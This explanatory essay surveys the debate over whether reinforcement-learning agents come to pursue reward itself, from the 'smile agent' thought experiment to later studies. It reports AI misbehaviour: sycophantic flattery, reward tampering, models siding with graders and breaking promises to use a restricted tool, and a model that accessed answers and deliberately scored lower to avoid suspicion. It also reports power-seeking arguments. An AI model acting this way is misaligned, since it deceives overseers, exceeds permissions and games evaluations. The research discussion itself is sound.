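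The plain policy gradient rule doesn't behave like this on average. In the earlier example of an agent that asks either what is funny or what will get a press, the second question earned only about 1.08 times as much reward. Friction should have kept the agent asking the first, but the second still took over. Under that rule, a question with slightly more reward takes over slowly, as long as the agent keeps trying both. Permanent friction has to come from something other than the rule, such as training that ends early or an agent that stops experimenting. The respondent did say that the amount of friction would depend on the agent's internal architecture.

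Under this model, the respondent thought the agent was very unlikely to fix on either the smile or the button press, as in the two stock stories, and about equally unlikely to fix on each, since they are only one step apart. The agent would more probably value something earlier in the chain than the smile, possibly something very strange.

An agent that can think strategically, however, could work out that a new rule is slightly better, test it and adopt it, even if it was strongly attached to the old one. But the respondent expected strategic thinking to develop after the agent's values had formed. The agent would then have a reason to protect those values by behaving as its trainers wanted, and would not turn itself into a reward maximiser. Friction therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Removing it may not help either, since a correction in *Convergence Towards World-Models* says that an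 agent without friction would probably pursue the reward signal directly.

### Can anyone predict the values at all?

One respondent doubted that the question could be answered yet and quoted a scenario by Yudkowsky. In it, a company keeps patching its AI's bad behaviour until the AI learns to hide its plans, and the AI's final goal develops from whatever happened to work during training. The best way to satisfy that goal might be to make tiny molecular shapes, a bit like paperclips. Turner called this very improbable and wasn't sure that it addressed the question. The respondent agreed that the particular outcome was improbable and said it was only an example.

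The respondent's rough story was that the agent would pursue some proxy, which training would move steadily closer to reward. Eventually the agent would become clever enough to seek reward in order to protect its proxy, and the proxy would then stop changing. Even this was too simple, because much depends on the exact order in which the agent learns things. A smile agent that learns about cameras before it learns to tell jokes could end up with different values from one that learns them in the opposite order.

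Turner doubted the stronger versions of this claim, arguing that whether children love their families doesn't depend much on the exact primary school curriculum. The respondent answered that later education often affects which causes people work for and how they vote, and asked Turner to name any value that an AI would probably acquire whatever the order. Both examples seem fair, but children also share a great deal of biology and upbringing, and it isn't clear what the smile agent would have in their place.

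Another commenter proposed looking for the answer during training, by finding the episodes in which new behaviour first appears and examining what changed in the network. This might be easier than identifying shards in the finished network.

### From jokes to large goals

Another respondent accepted Turner's picture for less intelligent systems but expected that, as systems improved, separate reward correlates would merge into more abstract ones corresponding to large-scale goals. For example, the smile agent might begin with jokes, presents and falling over, and later see them all as ways to amuse people. Turner's reply addressed a different part of the comment, about whether anyone really believed the frozen-smile story.

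*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a report from August 2022, gives a fuller version of the merging argument. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) developed the report into a paper with the same title. In the report, a policy follows heuristics when it goes straight from a situation to an action, and pursues goals when it represents possible outcomes and chooses based on their value. According to the report, most policies of the time mainly followed heuristics, but this would probably change as training covered longer and harder tasks.

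The report argues that the agent's goals are likely to be large because abstract concepts have no natural stopping point. Humans evolved to care about small groups in small territories, but many now have goals that concern the whole planet. Similarly, an agent that wants to amuse people has no obvious reason to stop at the people in one room, or at the end of the week. It could want to amuse only a few people and then stop, but according to the report, there is little reason to expect such limits to last as the agent gets smarter.

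This part of the argument is less secure than the claim about planning. People do care about some things everywhere in the world, but they also want many things in modest amounts, and few who enjoy making their friends laugh try to maximise laughter. The correlates could also merge in several ways. Jokes and pratfalls are both amusing, but both also attract attention, and an agent that wanted attention would behave very differently once it could get attention by other means.

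Another respondent tried to avoid predicting the goal. They said the rewards could strengthen many influences, such as those toward making certain kinds of creature think that things are going well, bringing about certain physical arrangements, or stimulating whatever delivers the reinforcement. They argued that most of these, extended into coherent behaviour, would lead the agent to gather resources and disregard what informed people would want, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more power and without interference.

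That would explain how people can expect disaster without knowing what the agent values. It also fits Turner's 80% claim, since an agent with an odd mixture of goals can have as much reason to seek power as an agent with a simple one. The weak point is the assumption that an influence on the agent's behaviour will become a coherent, open-ended goal. An agent that follows the rule "if near a person, then tell a joke" has little reason to acquire a power station, whereas an agent with the goal "make sure that as many jokes as possible get told" does have a reason.

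### What a pretrained model already knows

The remaining respondent argues that a pretrained model can learn that pressing the reward button would bring more reward than doing what people want, without first stumbling on the button. The respondent says GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, would give that answer if prompted. The respondent considers the smile task an especially bad case because people have discussed it so often that the model's training data probably includes those discussions.

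Turner replied that this was "a predictive fact in the world model" and not something that motivated the policy.

The discussion then turned to a more detailed scenario that doesn't require the model to want reward at the start. The model looks at its surroundings and past actions and assigns some probability to being in the "make humans smile" task it has read about. It then predicts what comes next, as it was pretrained to do. In many stories it has read, the AI tries to press the button, so the model produces an action aimed at pressing it. The press brings reward, and the update makes another press more likely, as in the earlier three-action example.

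One participant found this a pretty good argument, and it made them more inclined to think that developers should train a model's written reasoning rather than its outcomes. Someone in the same discussion suggested that reward might mostly teach a text-trained model which sort of person to imitate. Its behavior in new situations would then depend on what that sort of person is like, and perhaps little on the details of the task.

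Turner's distinction between knowing and wanting is sound, but this story gets around it because a prediction leads the agent to press the button the first time, and the reward then reinforces pressing. It also gives the kind of step-by-step account Turner asked for. Its weakness is that the agent may have received thousands of rewards for jokes before it can reach the button. The story works best if the agent reaches the button early, or if its pretraining still guides it in unfamiliar situations after all those rewards.

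The table compares the main answers.

| Answer | What the agent values | Mechanism | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact planner | A few simple things that accompanied reward | Compact policies fill more of the space of successful networks | Gradient descent strongly favours short descriptions |
| Goal generator | Different things in different situations | One compact rule turns each situation into a goal | Goals compress as well as plans do |
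| Causal chain | Something that comes before the smile, possibly strange | Early rules gain weight before the agent discovers the button | Friction blocks rules that are only slightly better |
| Order of learning | Nobody can yet say | Each thing learned affects what the agent learns next | Changes in the order have large effects on values |
| Merging goals | Something broad, pursued on a large scale | Separate correlates unite under abstract concepts | Abstract goals have no natural limit |
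| Power-gathering | Almost anything, with power as a means | Resources and control help with most goals | The agent's influences become coherent and open-ended |
| Pretrained knowledge | Pressing the button | The model predicts a press, tries it and earns reward | The agent can reach the button before other habits dominate |

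## What have later experiments shown about the competing answers?

Language models trained on people's approval are the closest real cases to the smile set-up. One of them went wrong in public in April 2025.

### Training on approval

That month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

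OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.95 to 0.81. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.85 to 0.75. The flattering answer wins whenever user ratings make up more than a third of the total, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

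This fits Turner's expectation that training would strengthen reward correlates. Agreeable answers tended to get a thumbs-up, and the model became more agreeable. But the episode doesn't show whether the model had learned a goal of winning approval, a goal of making users feel good, or only a habit of agreeing. A bundle of shards and a single goal of pleasing people would both produce this behavior in chat. The episode also provides little evidence about the button story, because a chatbot that can only write to its users has no way to force them to give a thumbs-up.

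The smile set-up could work better or worse than ChatGPT's. Its trainer is one person whose smiles are partly involuntary, while ChatGPT's users choose whether to click, but the trainer has no second signal to hold flattery in check. The trainer might also be slow to notice a problem. Before the new GPT-4o was released, the few users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. An agent that had learned to charm its trainer would also pass a test of whether people liked it.

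### Which correlates does training strengthen?

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates the process in a much simpler experiment. It uses a tabular policy, which stores its action probabilities in a table instead of computing them with a large network. Each action has a hidden quality, which determines its reward, and a trait, which doesn't affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany poor quality. If none of the available actions had the trait, training couldn't change how common it was.

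The Price equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, predicted these curves very well. In its simplest form it reads:

change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose an agent has four equally likely jokes, two of which earn a reward of 1 and two of which earn nothing. Both rewarded jokes and one of the unrewarded jokes mention a cat. The covariance between reward and mentioning a cat is 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.125, and dividing by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.25. If the agent repeats its jokes in proportion to the reward they earned, the share that mention a cat rises by that amount, from 75% to 100%, even if the trainer has no interest in cats.

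A table has no concepts, so this experiment can't show which correlates would influence an agent in new surroundings. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied that question using more than 100 training pipelines, which taught agents one task or several in sequence. They tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features strongly influenced their behaviour. A correlate's prominence therefore matters as well as its reliability. For the smile agent, a laughing face nearby may have more influence than a press in another room.

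Another small experiment is relevant to John Wentworth's argument that training favours compact policies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent learning to reach cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went directly to the cheese only in the last stage. Its policy became more complex at each stage, by a measure closely related to Wentworth's count of how many parameter settings implement a policy.

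The agent started with something simple, as Wentworth would expect, but switched to a more complex policy when that earned more reward. It also dropped an early proxy, the corner, which counts a little against the idea that friction keeps early proxies in place. But friction was only supposed to block slightly better rules, and the corner was a poor guide in most episodes.

### Turner's reassessment

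Language models have also learned to cheat on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this proved that reward was the optimization target after all. Turner said it did not. Such cheating is usually called "reward hacking", a term that has covered two different things since 2016. In specification gaming, the AI finds an unintended way to score well, such as hardcoding the answers to a test. In reward optimization, the AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. Turner says the observed cases are basically all specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about.

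Turner still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. The 2022 essay also made the empirical claim that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize their reward signal. Turner thinks the evidence so far supports this, and cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials (Turner counts 8), even though the function was obviously broken. The result is out of date as a measure of capabilities, because it describes a 2024 model and developers have since expanded reinforcement learning enormously.

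One of Turner's earlier arguments does not hold for language models. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to start early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent couldn't seek reward before it knew what reward was. But language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can think about it from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. One respondent to the smile exercise had made much the same point at the time, using GPT-3 as the example. Turner admits he did not deeply understand language models in 2022.

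Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of this early knowledge. Another reason is that models may have learned from their training data that smart AIs always try to get reward, and may act that way because they see themselves as smart AIs. Turner also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

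This last reason makes Turner's earlier 80% claim about how hard it would be to train a pure reward-maximiser look harder to justify. It doesn't strictly contradict the claim, since a model could put reward first when told to and still care about other things after reflection.

Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has published conditions under which that forecast would fail. Across diverse tasks, the system must choose more reward over completing the task in over 70% of cases where it can't have both. It must have acquired this preference through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations to maximise reward. It must also try to influence the reward signal, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. A second forecast would fail only if someone also showed that the behaviour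 doesn't come from imitating stories about misbehaving AI, perhaps by reproducing it in a model that had never read about AI.

### Whose side does a trained model take?

A model's motives are hard to test. When its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards doing the task, a model that wants to please the grader behaves like one that wants to do the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader.

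The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and office memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse this. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate:

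grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate when the grader dislikes them

A positive gap means the model sides with its grader over users. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader and users, because a model told only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it. They also avoid describing how AI models respond, because a model could copy those responses. Telling the model about the grader in a prompt works less well, since capable models often recognise a test. Some models reasoned that they should side with users because graders would reward that.

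The team tested the method by training versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

The main subject was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The team compared checkpoints, or saved copies, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

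In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time with the first set and 9% with the second. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. Believing that the grader, rather than leadership, wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training, but only by about 2 early on.

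The late checkpoint broke such promises at a rate close to this 87% before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it noticeably more dishonest. Its behavior changed much more when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then mostly kept its word. This is worrying in a different way, because the model could look honest whenever it thought that someone was grading honesty.

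The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes gaming a test from seeking reward, as Turner does. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without thinking about its grader. But the two seem to be connected. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat, and that version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5. Turner's distinction is still useful, but rewarding a model for gaming tests may encourage something closer to reward-seeking.

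Højmark and colleagues also discuss evidence from inside Anthropic's models. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal signs of unspoken reasoning about graders, which grew during training. When they steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. In 2022 Turner had answered the point about GPT-3 by saying that a model could know about reward as a predictive fact without being motivated by it. The steering result shows that, in this model at least, the representation of the grader affects behaviour.

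In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The trend found in o3 did not replicate. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers evidently doesn't always make a model side with its grader, and nobody has yet established which difference between the two models explains the result.

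### Could varied training favour reward-seeking?

The variety of the training tasks is one possible explanation. A toy model in *Physics of RL* compares thinking about reward with skills that work only in one environment. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking prevail over these skills even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more variety is required.

If an agent's attempts are spread over more tasks, it practices each task-specific trick less, but it practices thinking about reward just as much because that applies to every task. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over its tasks. In half of its attempts at each task, it uses a trick that works only on that task, and in 1% it thinks about what earns reward. With 10 tasks, it uses each trick 500 times and thinks about reward 100 times. With 100 tasks, it uses each trick only 50 times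 but still thinks about reward 100 times. If it starts out thinking about reward in only 0.1% of its attempts, it needs more than 500 tasks before it practices this more than any one trick.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test and compare such explanations, which they have so far mostly debated in words. The team also checked the framework across different models and training pipelines.

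The toy model adds support for Turner's earlier concession that a broad curriculum could help produce a reward-seeker. But varied training favors anything that transfers between tasks, including skills like arithmetic that have nothing to do with seeking reward. Trying to do what people want may transfer too, so variety alone doesn't determine which of the two motives an agent learns.

### Has anyone met Turner's conditions?

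The 87% figure is above Turner's 70% threshold, but it measures a different choice. Breaking the promise lets the model both finish the task and get the reward, so only honesty weighs against it. In the coding-style tests, the model can complete the task either way. One example looks like what Turner had in mind. A user asked for a random odd number, stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint returned 4. But the researchers picked that example as an illustration. Across their targeted evaluations, o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts.

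The o3 run comes much closer to meeting the condition about standard training. It was a real training run at a leading company, and the invented documents changed what the model believed about its grader without telling it to obey. But the run left out the safety training that a released model would normally get.

The evidence is weakest for interference with the reward signal. In up to a third of samples on some tests, some o3 checkpoints found and read the grader's code, but reading the code doesn't change how it scores answers. Anthropic reported a case closer to deceiving a grader, in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". One incident doesn't establish a reliable preference, and the model may have had some other reason to avoid attention.

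These results therefore don't overturn Turner's first forecast. They don't meet the conditions of his stricter one either, since all these models had presumably read a lot about AI before training. The two sides also define their terms differently. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on that representation, even if it does so to protect some other goal. Turner's reward optimizer needs no such representation but has to choose reward over the task, so a model could easily fit only one of the definitions.

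Asking the model about its motives won't necessarily reveal them. A remark such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" might express a real desire for reward, but it could equally be a loose way of talking about doing well or a phrase copied from stories about AI. One commenter described a model that responded to almost any question involving reward by speculating at length about what the questioner wanted it to think.

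### Did anyone mean literal reward?

Some readers think Turner's conditions test a view that almost nobody holds. One reader acknowledged often saying that reinforcement learning makes an AI "want to get reward", but meant only that the AI does things an untampered reward function would score highly. On this reading, whether the AI would overwrite the reward number in a computer's memory matters only in unusual cases, and there may be no such number after training. The reader added that, similarly, nobody expects evolution to make people spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes.

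Others in the same discussion did mean it literally. One thought it quite plausible that AIs would care about literal reward, since many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably. Turner also recalls that prominent writers were confidently predicting doom from reward optimization in 2022, and in the older button stories an AI does take control of its reward. The objection is fair to many people who use the phrase now, but it doesn't show that Turner made up the view he was arguing against.

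The distinction also matters in practice, because protecting the reward mechanism becomes much more important if a developer is confident that an AI wants the reward signal itself. In the smile set-up, an agent that wants the signal has a reason to take control of the button, whereas one that only games the task might keep its trainer smiling with flattery and leave the button alone.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a classic reward-seeker, which wants high reward in the current episode, is only one of several similar kinds of AI, and that some of the others are at least as plausible. For instance, a smile agent might mainly want its trainer to keep using it. It would work just as hard for smiles during training, but it wouldn't steal the button if it expected the trainer to shut the agent down in response.
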